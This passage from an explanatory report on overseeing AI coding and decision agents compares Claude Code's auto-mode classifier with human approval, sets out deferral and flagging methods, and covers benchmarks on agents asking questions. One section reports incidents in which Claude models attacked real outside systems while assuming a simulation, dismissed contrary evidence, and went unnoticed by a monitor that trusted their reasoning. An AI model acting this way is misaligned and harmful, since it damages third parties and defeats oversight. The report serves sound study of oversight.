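| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
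| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so human review of this quality adds almost nothing. The testers rejected only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rejection rate, so the testers and the classifier may have tended to miss the same commands.

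People stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles the experiments in which people searching for rare targets learned to answer "nothing there". But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

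### How far the result carries over

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. However, a gap of 800 to 6 is too large to come from small choices in the analysis.

The artificial setting could have made people look worse than they are. The testers were paid to get through coding tasks, and their own files were not at risk. Someone working on her company's database has more to lose and knows which tables matter. In the branches example, she also knows what she meant by "old", which the classifier has to infer from her messages.

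On the other hand, the commands were plainly dangerous, and if most testers missed those, they would probably have missed routine-looking ones too. The classifier may also do worse on routine-looking commands, as the March result suggests, though that test was small and used an earlier version. The study shows that people who click through prompts miss blatant dangers, but it doesn't show how a programmer who reads each prompt on her own project would compare with the classifier on a case like the branches.

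The published results also omit the classifier's false alarms in this study. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The low false alarm rate from March makes such indiscriminate blocking unlikely. At the software company Gusto, about one session in ten contained a block, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were justified.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4 per cent did. Unlike the testers' study, this evidence comes from people's own work. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and flagged sessions are not typical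 of all sessions.

### Responses from outside Anthropic

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He objected that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage when either a person or a classifier misses a dangerous command.

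How much the remaining 11 per cent matters depends on how many dangerous commands agents attempt. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, about an eighth as many. If both rates held in practice, auto mode would let more harm through only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous commands it attempts. Business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase.

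A test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that the classifier missed more on deliberately ambiguous requests than Anthropic had reported.

In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), Jeroen Vonk writes that he switched to auto mode by choice in June, but he saw the August change differently because a default also applies to people who never thought about it. In March Anthropic had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. Some of those people now get it without having chosen it. The study can't show how many, because each tester faced only one dangerous command, and a rate of 13.6 per cent could come from a small group who read everything or a large group who each read an occasional prompt.

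### How experienced users supervise the agent

Experienced users were already moving away from approving each step before the change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work the agent does after an instruction), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

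Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving actions in advance and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. More interruptions may therefore replace refusals without adding oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without stepping in.

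Few of the common reasons for interrupting had to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers gave Wu and colleagues similar reasons for stepping in, with 65 per cent choosing the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction and only 34 per cent choosing a risky or destructive command.

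Claude Code also stops on its own. On complex tasks it paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In over a third of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval for an action. The study did not establish whether it stopped at the right moments. A high rate of asking does not show that it did, because an agent can ask about many harmless choices and still delete the wrong branch without asking.

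### Why people question plans more than single steps

Users approved 97 per cent of individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. Part of this gap may arise because a plan bundles many choices together. If a plan contains 16 choices and a user has an independent 3 per cent chance of objecting to each, she will object to at least one, and so reject the plan, 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97^16), even if she examines each choice no more closely than she would at a single prompt. Users also commonly reject plans in order to refine them, so some of the 39 per cent may reflect second thoughts about the task rather than errors that the user caught.

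Still, people probably read plans more carefully than permission prompts. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, when the user is thinking about the task, whereas prompts can interrupt her dozens or hundreds of times a day. A plan also deals with things she already has an opinion about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user can compare a plan with what she wanted, but if she has left the choice of commands to the agent, she has little to compare a command with when a prompt appears.

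People can read a plan closely and still not judge it independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts a coding agent that favoured, at random, one of two defensible options for each of four choices of method. The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so the experiment did not measure missed errors, but it suggests that people can reject many plans and still let the agent make the choices within the plans they accept.

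A user also has to approve a plan before the agent has found out everything that matters. A careful user might well approve a plan to delete branches that nobody has used for a year. If one of them holds the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work, the agent may not find out until it has listed the branches and is about to delete them.

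## How an agent can recognise a case that only looks routine

An agent deleting old branches has no reason to pause over one that holds a colleague's unfinished work if it looks like the others. A difficult case can go unnoticed for three reasons, and each calls for its own method.

| Why the case is difficult | Invented example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is ambiguous. | A blurred payslip could read $1,100 or $1,700. | The model's estimate of its own chance of error |
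| The record is unlike earlier ones. | A claimant had 14 employers in one year. | Anomaly detection and conformal prediction |
| The record looks ordinary because the decisive fact is missing. | A fruit picker's total pay for the year looks like a steady wage. | A list of the facts the rule takes for granted |

### Ambiguous records

In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Language models often pick one year and answer. But the model has both figures in its input, so it could estimate its chance of being wrong and weigh the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking which year the person means.

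Let *p* be the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong decision does and *R* the cost of having a person review the case. Letting the decision stand costs *p* × *H* on average. Referring it costs *R*, if the reviewer always gets it right. The machine should therefore refer the case when

*p* × *H* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / *H*.

This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, adds the condition that a review must cost less than a wrong decision, since otherwise requesting one would never be worthwhile. The machine only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the machine decides the case if its confidence is above 80 per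 cent, whether that confidence is 88 or 96 per cent.

The threshold can also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of referral varies, as it would if some files needed an interpreter. The harm from a mistake also varies, since a mistaken demand for money usually hurts a family more than a mistaken payment does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong decision does $2,000 of harm and a review costs $40. The threshold is 40 / 2,000, or 2 per cent.

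| Applications | Estimated chance of error | Expected harm of each automatic decision | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 clear | 0.5% | $10 | Decide automatically |
| 80 slightly ambiguous | 5% | $100 | Refer |
| 20 very ambiguous | 40% | $800 | Refer |

Automating all 1,000 decisions would cost $33,000 in expected harm, and reviewing them all would cost $40,000. Under the rule, staff review 100 files for $4,000 and the other 900 cause $9,000 of expected harm, so the total is $13,000.

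Suppose that ten of the 900 clear applications come from fruit pickers and that the machine gets every one of them wrong. It gives each a 0.5 per cent chance of error, so its estimate of the total harm to the ten is $100, when the actual harm is $20,000. The true cost of following the rule is $32,900. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the pickers have the same score as the other 890 clear applications. Any threshold low enough to catch them would send all 1,000 files to staff.

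*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of decision. An agency whose model was overconfident about refusals could use this to refer more of them, but it still couldn't tell a picker from anyone else with the same score. Robodebt's averaging formula did not estimate a probability, so the agency using it had nothing to compare with a threshold.

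The rule also assumes the reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer has a chance *r* of getting the case wrong, the expected loss from a referral is *R* + *r* × *H*, and referral is worthwhile only when (*p* − *r*) × *H* > *R*. Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. Developers give the model past cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's decision, and it learns on which kinds of case people do better than it does.

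For example, suppose the machine has a 10 per cent chance of getting each of two files wrong. One depends on a payslip, which a reviewer misjudges 2 per cent of the time. The other depends on whether someone will still need help next year, which the reviewer gets wrong 12 per cent of the time. With the same harm and review cost as before, referring the payslip file cuts the expected cost from $200 to $80, while referring the other raises it from $200 to $280. This fits the evidence on overrides, in which staff often corrected factual errors but seldom improved on a machine's forecasts.

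Learning to defer works only if the developers know the right answers. Michigan's investigators made the same mistake as the computer by averaging wages, so a model trained to treat their findings as correct would have learned that the investigators were very reliable.

### Records unlike earlier ones

A model can give an answer with high confidence even when its training data included no records of that kind. Anomaly detection measures how different a record is from past ones, for instance by its distance from the most similar records on file, and doesn't use the model's answer. The claimant with 14 employers would stand out even if the model's answer about her benefit had high confidence.

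The agency then has to decide how strange a record must be before the system flags it, and conformal prediction offers a way to set that threshold. Suppose the agency scores 999 past records for strangeness, using a measure it has fixed beforehand. If a new record comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 1 per cent chance of being among the ten strangest. Flagging only records that rank in the top ten therefore limits false alarms to 1 per cent of ordinary records. It does not guarantee anything about how many unusual records the agency will miss.

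The same argument can be applied to the decisions themselves:

1. The agency takes 99 past cases whose right answers it knows and that the model did not learn from.
2. It scores each case by how badly the right answer fitted the model's prediction. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 70 per cent, the score is 0.3.
3. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cutoff.
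4. For a new case, it keeps every possible answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
5. If exactly one answer remains, the machine decides. Otherwise a person does.

The answers kept in step 4 will include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. With *n* past cases and a tolerated failure rate of α, the cutoff is the score whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, because a poor model leaves more answers on the list and sends more cases to staff.

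The guarantee depends on the new case and the past ones being exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population and could have arrived in any order. A recession or a change in the law can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the automatic decisions are right. If there are 100 new cases with two possible answers, and the system can't rule out either answer for 50 of them, those 50 go to staff. The ten expected failures could all be among the other 50, making 20 per cent of the automatic decisions wrong, and all ten could be fruit pickers. If the agency treats its own past decisions as the right answers, the guarantee covers only how often the system would reproduce them.

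Anomaly detection may also flag immigrants and people with unusual families whose claims are valid, and the Dutch scandal showed how extra scrutiny can harm such groups. It can miss edge cases that are too common to look strange, such as uneven pay under Robodebt. A detector given only yearly totals would not have picked up uneven pay anyway. One given each fortnight's pay might have, but then the agency would already have had the figures it needed to calculate the benefit correctly.

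### Records with the decisive fact missing

A fruit picker and an office worker who each earned $26,000 can have the same tax record. No analysis of that record can tell them apart, so an agent has to start from the rule it is about to apply:

1. It lists the facts the rule takes for granted.
2. It checks whether the record establishes each fact or only fits it. A record establishes a fact if it would have looked different had the fact been false.
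3. For each fact that the record does not establish, it works out what the decision would be if the fact were false.
4. If the decision would change, it compares the cost of finding out with the expected harm of guessing.

Here is the procedure applied to an invented case, in which an agency has inferred a debt from an annual income total.

| What the rule takes for granted | What the record contains | If the fact is false |
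|---|---|---|
| The pay belongs to this person. | Her tax number and date of birth match, which establishes it. | She owes nothing. |
| She worked there all year. | The employer gave the whole financial year as her dates, but many employers did that for people who left early. | The debt changes and may disappear. |
| She earned the same every fortnight. | The yearly total fits steady pay and seasonal pay equally well. | The debt changes and may disappear. |
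| She had the same job title all year. | Nothing | The decision stays the same. |

The agent should find out the dates and the fortnightly pay, but can ignore the job title. In the Robodebt example, the picker's false debt was $5,850 before the penalty. If a phone call costs $40, it is worth making when the chance that her pay was uneven is above 40 / 5,850, or about 0.7 per cent. The agency could justify skipping the call only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that her pay was steady, and most of the Australian department's clients did not have steady pay.

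Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how much a missing fact matters by the loss that even the safest plan could suffer while the fact is unknown. If the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the loss is zero and the agent need not ask. In one of their tasks, an agent plans a blend of sweets without knowing the current prices of two ingredients. It should ask about maltose, whose true price changes the best blend, but not about glucose syrup, whose true price lowers the profit without changing the blend.

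Tang and colleagues also give an example that complicates step 3. In a transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference on its own, but it changed the best plan once the other missing facts were known. An agent that considers its assumptions one at a time can therefore dismiss one that matters only in combination with others.

Finding out doesn't always mean asking a person, because the answer may already be in the agency's records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate when an agent should stop looking. Let *s* be the chance that the fact is in the records and *a* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

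*s* × *a* × (1 − *a*)^*k* / (1 − *s* + *s* × (1 − *a*)^*k*).

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the fact was recorded, and a search has a 60 per cent chance of finding a recorded fact, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 17 per cent after one failure and 8 per cent after two. Each failure makes it more likely that nobody recorded the fact, so at some point asking becomes a better option than searching again. The calculation assumes that the agent knows both chances and that answers are always correct, which a benefits agency could not count on.

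### Checking facts one at a time

Simply asking a language model whether anything is missing works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note differed from a sound one by a single error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, depending on the checker's design. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

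Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers did not fix the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better, though it still missed most of the omissions. One version detected 24.6 per cent of the flawed notes with 2.7 per cent false alarms, and another detected 36.9 per cent with 6.2 per cent. About a third of the improvement came from having the list, and the rest from requiring a verdict on every item.

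This supports the first two steps of the procedure, although the checkers had an easier task because the missing facts were in the transcript. An agent deciding on a debt has to think of seasonal work when no one has mentioned it. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

Language models also have trouble distinguishing what the evidence establishes from what it only suggests. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave models the files of real investigations into accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model had to request evidence and then either state the cause or leave the case open. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84 per cent of cases, but in 91 per cent of its answers it presented as established something that the evidence only suggested.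 It also stated a cause in 17 of the 41 cases where the official investigators could not determine one.

One of those 41 involved a small plane that failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Gemini wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined and closed the case anyway.

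Training can help. Bi and colleagues trained a much smaller model on examples of careful investigations, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97 to 35 per cent. It left 93.5 per cent of the undetermined cases open, but closed only 45 per cent of the cases it should have closed. Further training, which rewarded the model for correctly closing cases or leaving them open, raised its average accuracy on the two groups to 83.3 per cent. A rule based only on each file's source would have scored 83.0 per cent, because some agencies solve most of their cases and others solve few. When cases were compared only with others from the same source, that rule could score no better than 50 per cent, but the model scored 74 per cent, so it was using the evidence to some extent.

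### How often current models abstain and ask

In the most comprehensive early test, *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One asked how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had some internal grasp of whether a problem could be solved but failed to say when it could not.

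All these models are now old, and later research has focused on agents that can ask questions. Wang and colleagues summarise several studies from 2026. Suri and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants, which a question can settle, from uncertainty about the model's own predictions. In Edwards and Schuster's coding system, one part detects incomplete instructions and another writes the code. Gulati and colleagues found that the value of an answer depends on what is missing and how far the work has progressed.

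Agents differ greatly in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so, on average, 43 and 50 per cent of the way through their work, by which time an agent may have deleted something.

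An agent that asks often may just be asking about everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should carry out one task and stop or ask on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. The average score was 61 per cent when a tool was missing or broken, but 40 per cent when information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

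The agents were no more likely to hold back when a task involved changing something than when they only had to report on it. Under Chow's rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

A test can also penalise misses more than false alarms, since a miss usually does more harm. *Thomson* (2026) includes legal questions that leave out essential facts. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. A model that lists both missing facts and two irrelevant ones scores 0.83 out of 1, while a model that lists only one missing fact scores 0.56.

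Newer models still ask few useful questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23 per cent of attempts at information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24 per cent concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53 per cent concerned something the user had already stated. When an agent did ask about a missing requirement in an information task, it went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

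Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether agents ask about the facts that matter. In their 43 planning tasks, which included routes and staff rosters, a simulated colleague knew facts that were missing from the records, such as that one driver had to be back by 10:00. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. The colleague answered only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing.

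| Model | Questions per task | Initial plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28 per cent of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from not finding out the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the irrelevant ones. On most of the largest tasks, they no longer learned a higher share of the relevant facts than of the irrelevant ones. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions in each of these tasks but learned only 37 per cent of the relevant facts.

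The test bans general questions, which makes it harder than some real work, where a colleague might volunteer that a driver has to leave early. But a benefit claimant who does not know that the agency will average her pay has no reason to mention that her work is seasonal.

The final plans were better than the initial ones because the colleague could reject a plan and let the agent revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash improved a lot this way, although it asked almost no questions. In a system that is automated by default, decisions take effect without a colleague having the chance to reject them, so the initial plan better indicates how these models would do there.

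### Agents that explained the evidence away

An agent can also see the decisive fact and still carry on. Some tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests had problems that became visible only after the agent had started work. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the warning sign.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Every action therefore rested on a false assumption, and there was plenty of evidence against it.

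Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The company's researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1 per cent of its steps. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the results were real, which nobody had asked the model during the incident. But in 72 per cent of its steps the model had described what it saw as part of the simulation, so it hadn't simply overlooked the issue.

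An internal research model spent time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. It counted 31 per cent of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. The model almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers replayed the incident with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

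Models did not always stop when they recognised that they might be acting on a real system. When researchers replayed a key moment with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but was no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live. A reminder of which systems were part of the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent when given three steps earlier. An agent that checks its assumptions at the start may therefore need to check them again just before it does anything irreversible.

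Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop also helped. The research model's original target had shut down partway through its task. When researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of discovering the shutdown.

The conditions were unusual because the models had been told to attack a target and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

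The results from the separate copies suggest that a second model should check the evidence without first reading the agent's interpretation of it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and then treated the surroundings as simulated. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

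## What an agent should do with a case it has flagged

Detecting an edge case achieves nothing if the flag goes to someone who has no time to read it. Each flag an agent raises also takes time to read, which makes the reader less likely to get to the next one.

### How many flags a reviewer can read

In this invented example, a system makes 2,000 decisions a day. One reviewer can read 20 files properly in an eight-hour day, at 24 minutes each. If *λ* flags arrive at random each day and she can read *μ* on average, queueing theory gives the time a file waits before she opens it:

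average wait = (*λ* / *μ*) / (*μ* − *λ*) days.

| Share of decisions flagged | Flags a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 16 | 1.6 working hours |
| 0.9% | 18 | 3.6 working hours |
| 0.95% | 19 | 7.6 working hours |
| 1.1% | 22 | Keeps growing |

At 22 flags a day, the backlog grows by two files a day, so after 100 working days she is 200 files behind. The formula assumes that reading times vary a lot. Steadier times would shorten the waits, but she still couldn't keep up with 22 flags a day. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies the same formula to teams of reviewers and concludes that an organisation cannot set its flagging threshold separately from its staffing.

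A manager who dislikes the backlog may tell the reviewer to close every flag on the day it arrives. Suppose ten of the 2,000 decisions are edge cases. When the system flags 0.8 per cent of decisions, it catches six of them, and she reads all 16 flagged files and corrects all six. The agency then lowers the threshold to catch more, and the system flags 2 per cent, or 40 files, eight of them edge cases. To meet the manager's deadline, she reads 20 and closes the other 20 unread. If she can't tell which files are edge cases before reading them, she will read about four of the eight. The agency now flags more edge cases than before but corrects fewer, and its records list all eight as reviewed by a person.

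Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when the volume is high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. It also cites a 2025 study in which sending people selected cases, rather than having them oversee everything, improved detection by about 15 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

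*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When flags exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week. Some cases will still have to wait under a cap, but managers must choose them openly, so other people can audit and dispute the decision. Without a cap, tired reviewers make that choice unnoticed by skimming some cases.

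### Handovers in Alibaba's customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 randomly assigned workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while they dealt with their other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. One program monitored the agent's chats for requests beyond the agent's abilities, another monitored them for signs of frustration or doubt, and either could pass a chat to the worker. Workers could also step in unprompted. A worker who took over a chat had to finish it.

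The agent made standard chats about 15 per cent shorter but lowered their average rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. To find out how well handovers worked, the researchers matched each of 11,069 of the agent's chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| How the worker became involved | Chats | Length | Customers returning with the same problem within 7 days | Rating |
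|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a technical limit | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper estimates the changes in length on a logarithmic scale and reports them as percentages without converting them, which overstates the time saved in the last row (65 per cent). The table gives the converted figures.

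After a technical handover, customers waited longer but were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout. Handovers of frustrated customers went much worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to timing and effort. The software tended to detect frustration late in a chat, after several unproductive exchanges, whereas technical and unprompted handovers came much earlier. Workers who took over chats with frustrated customers then sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other handovers. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, though they expressed as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers tried less because they thought the chat could not be saved. Money may have mattered too, since workers were paid per chat and earned less per hour when they spent a long time with an angry customer.

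However, nobody randomised what triggered a handover. The matching accounted for the customer's mood in the first message, the type of problem and the worker's record. But everyone in the frustrated group had by definition become unhappy, while many of their matches never did, so part of the gap would probably have appeared whoever handled the chat. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when the agent finished a chat alone, which suggests many customers disliked dealing with it. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that these handovers failed, because no other group showed a clear increase.

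Still, the results favour handing a case over as soon as the agent finds that it lacks a fact or power it needs, rather than waiting for a complaint. They also help in deciding who should receive the case. Full-time supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend all day with annoyed customers and could lose touch with ordinary work. The supervisors in the experiment kept serving their own customers as well. Those customers' ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors switched away from their chats less often. The experiment did not compare these supervisors with full-time ones.

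### When several agents share one person

Asking early can still be a mistake if the question delays the answer to a more important one. Wang, Liu and Wang built their formula for failed searches, described earlier, into a model of several agents that rely on one person. Each agent is missing one fact it needs for its task. In each period, it can search the records for that fact or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The best plan minimizes the total burden of delay, searching, interruptions and answering.

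Because each failed search lowers the chance that the next will succeed, an agent with no other work should search a limited number of times and then ask. The limit depends on how bad an interruption is compared with delay. In one example, the agent should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, after one failed search if it is as bad as 3 periods, and after three if it is as bad as 8. The agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

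An agent with other work to do may do better to ask for missing information sooner. Suppose an agent buying supplies doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date. If it still has to calculate each supplier's full price, it can ask the manager and do the calculations while it waits, instead of spending that time searching old orders. If it has finished the calculations, it loses nothing by searching first. In a numerical example with a 50 per cent chance that the fact is in the records, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily making worse use of people's time.

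It might seem sensible to give each question a score and answer the highest first, but no score based on one task alone always gives the best order. Take three purchases:

- A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and there is a 75 per cent chance that its missing fact is in the records.
- B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10 per cent chance.
- C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person knows the answer.

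If only A and B are waiting, answering A first is slightly better (6.10 against 6.14, where lower is better). When C joins them, answering B first becomes better (7.36 against 7.65), even though nothing about A or B has changed. While the person deals with B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting.

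The researchers' own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and adds up these estimates. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible and was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. The researchers also tested the method with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers, while a script simulated the person. It had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied for the lowest in the other. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, its cost was 11 per cent lower than that of a version that ignored competition between agents, but the test used only ten sets of tasks and the difference varied widely among them. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two versions behaved identically.

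These savings depend on several assumptions, above all that every answer is correct. A claimant might misunderstand a question about her "usual" pay, and a hurried manager might guess. If answers were sometimes wrong, asking would be worth less, and an agent would have reason to keep checking the records after getting a reply. The model also assumes that the person never tires, so the fiftieth answer of the day is as good as the first, and that the agents know in advance how often the person is available. When the researchers had the method underestimate availability, its cost rose to about 10 per cent above the optimum in the worst case.

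### What a useful flag contains

A reviewer can work faster and more fairly if the flag names the fact in doubt, which the Dutch benefits reviewers never learned. For the fruit picker with the false Robodebt-style debt, a flag might look like this:

| Part of the flag | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Fact in doubt | Whether she earned the same amount every fortnight |
| Evidence that she did | The employer gave the whole financial year as her dates of work |
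| Evidence that she did not | The employer is an orchard, and she reported no earnings for 13 fortnights in a row |
| What would change | With steady pay she owes $5,850; if she earned nothing while on benefits, she owes nothing |
| Deadline | Friday, when the debt notice is due to go out; without an answer, the agency holds the notice |
| Recipient | A compliance officer who can require payslips from the employer and cancel the debt |

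An agent should present the evidence on both sides when it flags a case, because people tend to adopt an agent's view, as the data analysts did with their coding agent. If the agent argues for one answer, the reviewer may accept it before opening the file.

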